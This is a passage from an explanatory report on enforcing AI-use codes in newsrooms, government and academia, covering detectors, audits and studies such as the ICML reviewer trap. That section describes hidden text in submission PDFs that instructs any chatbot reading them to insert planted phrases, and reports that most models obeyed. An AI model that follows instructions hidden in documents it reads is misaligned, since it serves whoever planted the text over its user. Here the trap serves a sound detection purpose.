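Few outsiders have the right to inspect how a newspaper's staff use AI, but several bodies can inspect a government department. Public auditors, such as the Government Accountability Office in the United States, can ask for documents, interview officials and publish what they find. They report to the legislature and can recommend changes, but they can't force a department to accept them.

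Large American agencies also have an inspector general, whose office is part of the agency but independent of its managers. The office can investigate individual employees as well as programmes. If it suspects a crime, it passes the case to prosecutors. Otherwise it reports to the agency's leaders, who decide whether to discipline anyone.

Privacy regulators can sometimes give orders, as OVIC did when it made the Victorian department block chatbots for child protection staff. Their powers cover only personal information, so they usually can't act on an invented court case in a policy paper. Courts become involved when somebody sues or when a document comes before a judge. They mostly apply laws rather than a department's internal code, and a citizen normally can't sue just because an official ignored the code.

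In 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audited the Pentagon's oversight of responsible AI use and found weaknesses in how it was staffed and organised.

That check covered offices and procedures, and GAO's broader review in 2025 relied on what officials told it. To test whether employees follow a code, auditors could instead draw a random sample of official documents, ask for any prompts used to produce them, and find out who compared the output with its sources. American agencies may have to keep prompts as federal records, so some of this evidence should exist. The Victorian department came close to such an audit when it reviewed a year of one unit's cases, but only after a bad report had reached court.

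Senior people can also sometimes exempt themselves or their agency. A US agency's chief AI officer can waive individual safeguards for high-impact systems, and CISA's acting director got an exception to his department's block on ChatGPT. These exemptions may be justified, and the rules provide for the chief AI officer's waivers, but ordinary staff don't have the same option. A caseworker, for example, can't waive the rule against pasting a claimant's file into a free chatbot.

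### Logging and blocking

Logging and blocking work best for enforcing the rule on confidential information, because typing the text into the wrong tool is itself the breach. They help little in checking whether people review AI output, since a reporter might confirm a quotation by phone, which the logs would not record, or leave the source open on screen without reading it.

Logging prompts to enforce a newsroom's confidentiality rule also creates a new confidentiality risk. A complete record of reporters' prompts would contain unpublished stories and possibly clues to sources, and a hacker or a court order could expose it. The newsroom could keep less, for instance by recording only which tool a reporter used and when, but then it couldn't tell whether the reporter had entered sensitive text.

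Monitoring can in principle apply equally to senior and junior staff. CISA's system raised alarms about the agency's acting director, even though he had permission to use ChatGPT. But employers choose what to monitor, and software that watches reporters' browsers won't detect that the company has put an unreviewed chatbot on its homepage.

### AI detectors and false accusations

An editor who suspects that AI wrote an article may use a detector. In September 2026 Press Gazette, which also keeps the best-known list of AI scandals, launched a tool called Made by Humans to help publishers avoid misleading AI-generated content (Ponsford, 2026, *Press Gazette launches newsroom tool to stop AI fakes before publication*). But Kevin Edwards, an editor at the Mississippi Free Press who had published a column by a fake author, told readers that detectors "aren't very reliable".

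Detectors have improved, and the best now wrongly flag very few human-written articles. The danger comes from running them on everything. If f is the false positive rate and n is the number of articles a reporter writes in a year, the chance that the detector wrongly flags at least one of an honest reporter's articles is

1 − (1 − f)^n

Russell and colleagues measured a false positive rate of 0.10% on opinion pieces from before ChatGPT. At that rate, a reporter who writes 200 articles a year without using AI has about an 18% chance of at least one false flag. In a newsroom of 50 such reporters, about nine would face a false flag within a year.

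Requiring two flags before asking questions reduces this to about one of the 50 reporters. But the calculation assumes the detector's mistakes are random. If it tends to misread a particular style, such as the formulaic prose of court reports, it will repeatedly flag the same innocent person, and each flag will look like confirmation.

Having people judge whether a text is AI-written by its style isn't a safe alternative. The Sydney Morning Herald pointed to lists of three, short contrasting sentences and unnecessary jargon in Ellis's article. She had used AI, but plenty of academics wrote like that before it existed. An editor who makes an accusation on such evidence could damage someone's career over their writing habits.

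An editor can get fairer evidence by treating the flag as a reason to ask the writer for notes, recordings, earlier drafts and the document's version history, which shows whether the text grew gradually or arrived in one block. The version history isn't conclusive, because some people draft in another program and paste in the result. Asking for the same evidence for a few unflagged articles would show how often honest writers can't produce it either.

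Enforcement has relied heavily on writers admitting that they used AI. Ellis, Preston, Tarnawsky, Vandermeersch and Edwards of Ars Technica all did so, and their editors did not have to prove it. A writer who denied everything would have been harder to punish, particularly if the article contained no false quotation or copied passage. Punishing admitted use severely gives other writers a reason to lie, so it would make sense for newsrooms to treat concealment as worse than the use itself.

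Staff and freelancers also face different risks when the evidence is doubtful. A unionised reporter may be able to make the employer justify a dismissal before an arbitrator. If an AI detector wrongly flags a freelancer's work, the freelancer may stop getting commissions without learning why.

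## Whether codes change what people do

An AI code changes practice if staff behave differently from how they would have without it. Researchers can't observe that difference directly, so they have to compare similar organisations with and without a code, or one organisation before and after it adopts one. Either way, they need a measure of behaviour that doesn't rely on self-reports, such as the share of a newsroom's AI-assisted articles that carry a label.

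Comparing outlets that have a code with those that don't can mislead, because outlets that write one may already be more careful. Comparing outlets before and after they adopt a code can also mislead. AI use is rising almost everywhere, so staff may use more AI a year later even if the code held some of them back. Comparing the change at outlets that adopt a code with the change at outlets that don't removes much of both problems. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that labelling rises from 5% to 15% of AI-assisted articles at outlets that adopt a code, and from 5% to 8% over the same months at outlets that don't. The estimated effect of the code is then about seven percentage points, not ten.

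### What researchers know about newsrooms and government

No such study of a newsroom or a government department seems to exist yet. CNTI's review of research on newsroom codes mostly describes their contents. For newspapers, the closest evidence comes from the first sample in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*. Five of the seven papers whose policies required disclosure complied, but only on weather forecasts and similar reports. Most other evidence comes from asking people.

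For government, the best evidence is a survey of staff awareness. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues, 2026) reports a March 2025 survey of 3,362 public sector workers in Britain, the United States, South Africa and seven EU countries. Only 8% of the British respondents knew of the framework on generative AI that Britain had published for central government fourteen months earlier, the forerunner of its AI Playbook.

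That sounds worse than it is, because only 21% of the British respondents worked in central government. But even if everyone who knew of the framework worked there, they would be fewer than four in ten of the central government staff in the sample. The real share may be lower still, because 9% of the American respondents said they knew of the British framework, so some people probably claim to know documents they have never seen.

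Among the British respondents, 65% said there wasn't enough guidance on AI. The share using generative AI had risen from 22% in the team's 2023 survey to 55%. Esnaashari and colleagues conclude that the rules exist but don't reach the people who need them. Frontline staff used generative AI slightly more than their colleagues but knew less about the guidelines. The respondents were paid volunteers from an online panel, so the exact percentages don't describe the whole public sector.

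Results from a single employer are no better. *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (2026), a case study of eleven teams in one software organisation, asked 65 people about AI policy there. Forty-one knew of no policy, 18 knew of one but were unclear on the details, and six said they knew the policy and followed it. The study doesn't establish whether there was a policy. Unless the rules differed between teams, either the 41 were unaware of an existing policy or the other 24 were mistaken in thinking there was one.

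### A code that changed to fit the practice

*The GenAI Catch-22* comes closer to a before-and-after study, because it followed four large Norwegian newsrooms from January to November 2025, through a parliamentary election. In January the rules in all four required a clear label on content made with the help of generative AI. By the autumn the tabloid Dagbladet had dropped its labels, and its competitor VG had replaced a strict labelling rule with a vaguer promise to explain how AI is part of its journalism. Both now linked from the bottom of every article to general information about AI. Managers said AI was used in so many steps of the work that labelling each use had become too complicated.

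The newsrooms changed the rule to match what their journalists were already doing. A study that measured only staff compliance with the current code would have found an improvement, because the code now required less.

The four newsrooms also published quizzes that help voters find the party closest to their views. Readers completed NRK's quiz 2.9 million times, in a country where 3.2 million people voted. Most of the journalists who made the quizzes used AI extensively, but none of the quizzes had an AI label.

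Staff still followed the rule on human review, but they differed on how much checking it required. The broadcaster TV2 gave its quiz to a student intern trained in checking AI output. She asked follow-up questions when an answer looked wrong, but not consistently when it looked right, and four or five errors got into the quiz. At Dagbladet, colleagues checked the quiz before publication, but the journalist who made it didn't know whether they had used AI to do so.

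The election also allows a small comparison of newsrooms with and without a particular rule. NRK, the main public broadcaster, had a policy against offering the audience services that run on generative AI. The other three had no such rule and planned election chatbots, but launched none because the systems weren't accurate enough and test users showed little interest. NRK might therefore have gone without an election chatbot even without its policy. The rule may have made some difference outside the election, since VG launched a general chatbot that spring and later withdrew it.

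These findings rest on 13 interviews with nine people, and one of the two researchers was on leave from a job at NRK. They are good evidence of how newsrooms can bend a code, but four newsrooms in one country can't show how often this happens. Thurman and colleagues asked 1,004 British journalists whether their outlet had AI guidelines and how often they used AI for each of 31 tasks, so the survey data would allow at least a rough comparison of outlets with and without guidelines.

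### Five thousand scientific journals

The largest comparison of this kind comes from scientific publishing. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) covers 5,114 leading journals and the 5.2 million papers they published between January 2021 and June 2025. It appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in February 2026.

In January 2025, about 70% of the journals had a policy on authors' use of AI. Of these, 3,556 required authors to disclose it, 27 banned it and two allowed it without disclosure. The researchers found no policy for the other 1,529 journals.

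He and Bu estimated AI use from the words in the papers' abstracts. Chatbots favour some adjectives, such as "pivotal" and "intricate", more than human authors do. If a group of abstracts mixes human and AI writing, the frequency of each adjective should lie somewhere between its human rate and its AI rate:

observed rate = (1 − α) × human rate + α × AI rate

where α is the share of AI content. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "pivotal" appears in 1% of human abstracts and 11% of AI abstracts. If it appears in 3% of one month's abstracts, α is 20%. The real method uses all the adjectives together and chooses the α that makes the observed frequencies most likely. It gives an estimate for a group of papers and can't identify which authors used AI.

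AI content rose steeply from 2023, along roughly parallel lines in journals with and without a policy. The average monthly growth rate, in logarithms, was 0.042 at journals with a policy and 0.059 at those without one, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.722). He and Bu also found no significant difference when they repeated the comparison by academic field, by authors' countries and by how much of a journal is free to read.

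They checked their estimates against a list of 110 telltale words, a count of words that became unusually common after 2022, and the commercial detector ZeroGPT. All three showed the same rise. This agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because the first two methods also depend on vocabulary, and any two measures that climb after 2023 will correlate. But errors in the estimates matter less here than they would in accusing an author, because the comparison between the two groups still holds if the method overstates AI use equally in both.

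### Limits of the journal comparison

The growth comparison tests whether policies slow the growth of AI use, but most of the policies weren't designed to do that. Among journals that allow AI, 96.8% permit it for writing and editing. Authors who may use AI as long as they disclose it have little reason to use it less. Only 27 journals banned AI, and He and Bu thought these too few to analyse as a separate group.

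Another problem is that He and Bu know which journals had a policy in 2025 but not when each policy began. A journal that introduced its policy in December 2024 counts as having had one throughout. If a policy cut AI use by a fifth but had been in force for only half of a journal's papers, the data would show a cut of a tenth. Publication delays obscure the effect further, because authors wrote many of the papers months before they came out.

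Journals also chose whether to have a policy, and some may have written one because their editors were seeing a lot of AI text. That would make AI use look higher at journals with policies and could hide a real drop caused by the policies.

The study's statistical certainty is also limited. It covers 5.2 million papers, but its test compares monthly growth rates, so it has only about 30 data points in each group. If the logarithms are natural, the two groups' average growth rates would multiply AI content by about 3.5 and 5.9 over 30 months. A gap that large would matter, but the monthly figures vary too much for the test to distinguish it from chance. The parallel lines suggest that the true gap is small, but the study can't rule out a modest effect.

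He and Bu's data could support a better test. Between January and October 2025, nearly 800 more journals began to require disclosure, and most of them previously had no policy. Researchers could compare papers in these journals before and after the change with papers in journals that still had no policy.

### Seventy-six disclosures

Disclosure rates are a fairer measure of policies that mostly ask for disclosure, and they give a much worse result. In a full-text search of 75,172 papers published since 2023, He and Bu found 76 (about 0.1%) whose authors disclosed using AI for writing.

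Two-thirds of the 76 papers appeared in journals with an AI policy, roughly what chance would produce, since about 70% of the journals had one. The comparison is crude, because the sample favours papers that are free to read, and journals with a policy may account for a larger or smaller share of it than 70%. But it gives no sign that a journal's policy made its authors more likely to disclose AI use.

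The disclosure rate rose from 0.01% at the start of 2023 to 0.43% in the first quarter of 2025. He and Bu suggest that policies may be gradually encouraging openness. That is possible, but the sample has only 4,513 papers from 2025, so the latest rate represents about 20 disclosures at most. A general change in attitudes could also explain the rise.

For the same quarter, He and Bu estimate that about 40 papers showed signs of AI use for every one that disclosed it. Not all of the papers that didn't disclose it broke a rule, because some journals exempt light editing, and the method can't distinguish an author who had a chatbot write a section from one who used it to correct grammar.

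The search may also have missed disclosures because it covered the methods and acknowledgements sections, while some journals ask for a statement just before the references, in a cover letter or in the submission system. Medical journals that looked at their own submissions found far more. *Author AI Disclosure in JAMA Network Journal Submissions*, a letter, reports that up to 6% of submissions to the American Medical Association's journals disclosed AI use, and cites a rate of 5.7% at 49 BMJ Group journals in 2024. Both figures are more than ten times He and Bu's highest, though still low if most researchers use AI. The difference may come from the fields or from how those publishers ask, and editors may see disclosures that readers never do.

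Alex Glynn, who works on research literacy at the University of Louisville, told *The Scientist* that the study's approach was better than some others (Bradford, *AI Policies Fail to Reduce Undisclosed AI Use*). But he doubted its overlapping categories of permitted use. He also objected to the description of authors who don't disclose AI use as cautious. "I would describe it as a lie," he said, comparing non-disclosure to hiding a conflict of interest. He wants publishers to drop vague exemptions such as the one for "light editing".

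Glynn's view is harsh on authors who didn't know the rule or thought it didn't apply to them. Avi Staiman, who runs a language-editing company for academics and trains researchers in using AI, writes on the publishing blog The Scholarly Kitchen that some authors don't realise software they already use contains AI, and others decide for themselves that a task doesn't count. But the main reason researchers give him for not disclosing AI use is fear that an editor or reviewer will hold the disclosure against them. Some also know that journals rarely check. Staiman's company gets a growing number of requests to remove signs of AI from texts, so some authors are evidently trying to hide their use of it.

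### From journals to employers

Employers have much more power over their staff than journals have over authors. A journal may deal with an author once every few years, and the worst it can usually do is reject or retract a paper. An employer pays its staff, trains them, supplies their software and can dismiss them. A newspaper's rule could therefore work even though thousands of similar journal policies apparently haven't.

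That power only helps if somebody notices a breach, and newsrooms often depend on outsiders for that. The journal results probably apply best to newspapers' guest writers, who, like journal authors, have another job and little contact with the editor. An employer that publishes a code and does nothing more may also get similar results.

Outside enforcement can also change what an organisation does. Politico, for example, shut down both of its disputed AI products after losing the arbitration. The rule there applied to managers, but the best-documented case of how checks and penalties affect individuals again comes from science.

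### A trap for reviewers

Scientists who submit papers to the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) often have to review other submissions. For 2026, the conference offered two policies. Policy A banned reviewers from using AI language models, and Policy B let them use the models to understand a paper and polish a review.

Reviewers stated their preference, and the conference assigned Policy A only to those who had chosen it or said they would accept either policy. Authors could require Policy A for their own papers. According to ICML's *Intro LLM Policy*, any reviewer who was an author on such a paper had to be willing to follow Policy A as well.

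*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers then checked. They hid text in the PDF of every submission that told any chatbot reading it to include two particular phrases in its review. They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so the chance of a given pair was less than one in ten billion. A reviewer who uploaded the PDF and copied out the chatbot's answer would probably submit both phrases without noticing.

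The trap caught 795 reviews by 506 people, or about 1% of all reviews. A person checked every flagged review to make sure the reviewer wasn't merely pointing out the hidden text. The organisers estimated the chance of wrongly flagging even one review at one in 10,000. Running an ordinary AI detector on every review would be far more likely to produce a false accusation.

ICML deleted the reviews and rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because the reviewer responsible for each had broken the rule. It also removed 51 people from its reviewer pool because more than half of their reviews had come from AI. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* warns that the conference may respond to this kind of breach by rejecting every paper the reviewer has co-authored. Rejection also penalises co-authors, who may have done nothing wrong.

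The true number of breaches was higher. In tests before the deadline, most models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time. If they followed it 80% of the time during the reviews, the 795 cases imply about 1,000 copied reviews. Reviewers who reworded the answer or removed the hidden text would have escaped detection. The hidden instruction was public knowledge for almost the whole review period, which makes it more surprising that so many reviewers were caught. The 1% figure covers all reviews, including those under Policy B, so the rate among people who had promised not to use AI must have been higher.

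ICML's case shows that an organisation can detect breaches with very little risk to honest people, and that some people will break a clear rule they had accepted. It doesn't show whether penalties deter anyone, because there was no comparable group of unchecked reviewers. Letting reviewers choose their rule may have prevented more breaches than the threat of penalties did, since those who strongly preferred to use AI were allowed to. The 2027 figures would help show whether penalties work, though reviewers may by then have learned to avoid the trap while still using chatbots. Another conference, ICLR, also announced that it would reject papers with extensive undisclosed AI use.

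Newsrooms would struggle to copy ICML's method of planting phrases in documents, because ICML controls the PDFs its reviewers read, while reporters get their material from courts, companies and interviews. A government department could plant phrases in its own files, but its staff might then trust it less.

### What people take a rule to mean

ICML's Policy A was hard to misread, but most AI codes allow some uses and not others, which makes them harder to interpret. *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026) showed freelance workers client policies ranging from a ban on AI to full automation and asked what each one allowed. Their answers varied widely for nearly every policy except the explicit ban. Misunderstandings were greatest for intermediate rules such as "AI for minor tasks".

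Freelancers tended to think that restrictive policies allowed more than they did and that encouraging policies allowed less. A newspaper that tells contributors to use AI only for small tasks can therefore expect some of them to go too far, even if they are trying to comply. Freelancers who had already worked under explicit AI policies read new ones more accurately, so a clear policy from one client may help them understand the next client's.

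The tone of a rule can matter as well. *Wording Matters* (2026) reports interviews with 20 instructors and 20 students about nine rules drawn from the AI policies of 101 American universities. Students said they would disclose AI use if a rule invited them to, but hide it if the same requirement read like a threat. Instructors in the same subject interpreted the same wording in incompatible ways. The policies were more specific about what they forbade than about how to show compliance. These are interview responses, and students may behave differently when a real grade is at stake.

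This makes the ICML approach risky for rules on disclosure. It is also another reason to punish concealment more severely than AI use itself.

Explaining the rules in person may help. *LLM Company Policies and Policy Implications in Software Organizations* (2025) found that most of the companies in its interviews told staff about their AI rules only by word of mouth, email or company-wide announcement. Managers generally thought training worked better than referring people to a document, but nobody measured this. In *Generative AI Uses and Risks for Knowledge Workers in a Science Organization* (2025), many staff were confused about how to handle AI in publications, which training with examples could presumably fix.

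Training won't be enough where staff know the rule but can't keep following it. The Reuters Institute reports that Scroll, an Indian news site, found that checking AI output was wearing out its staff and now limits how much of this work they have to do. The limit may improve human review more than adding to the code would, though Scroll has published no figures on errors before and after the change.

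### Codes as encouragement

Employers also write rules that push staff to use AI. VG, the Norwegian tabloid, told its journalists to run any new idea through an AI service before discussing it with a colleague. It regularly measured how many were using AI, and the share reached a record 60% during the 2025 election, against a goal of 80%. This encouragement may have increased use, but use was rising in other newsrooms too, and *The GenAI Catch-22* gives no figure from before the rule.

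Managers can monitor compliance with VG's rule more easily than with a rule on human review, because they can count logins but can't easily measure how carefully somebody read a summary. If a newsroom sets a target for use but none for checking, its staff will reasonably conclude that use matters more.

Even an ordinary code can encourage nervous staff to use generative AI, because it tells them what they may do. Nirschl, Glas and colleagues (2026), in *Chat First, Worry Later*, surveyed 224 people in Europe who used ChatGPT at work. Of these, 103 said their employer had rules on generative AI, and 121 said it had none or that they knew of none. People with rules used ChatGPT for a wider range of tasks and scored better on an 11-question test of how ChatGPT stores and processes data, although scores were low overall.

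The rules were mostly restrictions, such as removing names from prompts or not entering personal information, yet staff who had them did more with ChatGPT. In workplaces without rules, people who worried about privacy used it less often and for fewer tasks, probably because they had only their own judgement to rely on. Where there was a code, it may have reassured people with the same worries.

The survey can't establish that the rules caused the difference. Employers whose staff use AI for many tasks have more reason to write rules, and staff who know a lot about ChatGPT are more likely to know their employer's policy. The survey also included only people who used ChatGPT, so it would have missed anyone who stopped because of a code.

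The public sector figures don't show a simple link between employers' support and use either. In South Africa, just over half of respondents said their organisation had adopted AI, and 84% used generative AI. But use was higher in the EU countries than in Britain (65% against 55%), although fewer respondents there said their organisation had adopted AI (19% against 36%). Esnaashari and colleagues point out that the South African respondents were younger and more often worked in technology.

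If codes do encourage AI use, total use is a poor measure of whether they work, because a good code might increase AI use and labelling while reducing leaks. Researchers therefore have to measure the effect of each of the three common rules separately.

### How many articles a proper test would need

Disclosure is the easiest of the three to test. A newspaper group could give a new disclosure rule to randomly chosen reporters a few months before the rest, then compare how often the two sets of reporters label their AI-assisted articles. *GPT Adoption and the Impact of Disclosure Policies* (2025) shows that experiments inside a company are feasible. It reports one run during a training session at a consulting firm, in which researchers told a random subset of mid-level managers when analysts had used AI.

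The number of articles depends on how big an effect the test should be able to detect. If p₁ is the share of AI-assisted articles with a label under the old rule and p₂ the share under the new one, each group needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The number 7.85 comes from the conventional choices of a 5% chance of finding an effect when there is none (5% significance) and an 80% chance of finding a real effect of the chosen size (80% power). For a rise from 5% to 15%, the part in square brackets is 0.0475 + 0.1275, or 0.175, and the squared difference is 0.01. So n is 7.85 × 0.175 / 0.01, or about 140 articles in each group.

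| Rise in the share of AI-assisted articles with a label | AI-assisted articles needed in each group |
|---|---|
| From 5% to 25% | About 50 |
| From 5% to 15% | About 140 |
| From 5% to 10% | About 430 |
| From 5% to 7.5% | About 1,470 |

In the American audit, the detector flagged about 9% of articles. At that rate, each group would have to publish roughly 1,540 articles for the researchers to find 140 AI-assisted ones. A newsroom with an internal register of AI use could find AI-assisted articles more easily, but only if reporters fill it in honestly, and those who do are probably the ones who would label their articles anyway.

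The formula also assumes that each article is a separate decision. In reality, a reporter who labels one article will probably label the next, so ten articles by one person tell researchers less than ten articles by ten people. If each reporter contributes m articles and ρ measures how similar a reporter's articles are to one another (from 0 for no similarity to 1 for complete similarity), the researchers have to multiply n by

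1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With ten articles per reporter and a guessed ρ of 0.2, the multiplier is 2.8, so each group needs about 390 AI-assisted articles from 39 reporters.

The researchers would also have to count how many AI-assisted articles each group publishes. If the new rule made some reporters stop using AI because they don't want a label under their name, the remaining AI-assisted articles would come from people who don't mind labels, and the share with a label would rise even if no reporter had become more open. Reporters might also reword AI text so that the detector misses it. Interviews and document histories for a few randomly chosen articles in each group could show which of these had happened.

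Few local newspapers have 78 reporters who use AI, but a chain could run the test across several of its papers. It would need to keep reporters from hearing about the new rule early from colleagues in the other group. The simplest way is to introduce the rule one newspaper at a time, in random order. This design needs even more articles, because reporters at the same paper share editors and habits.
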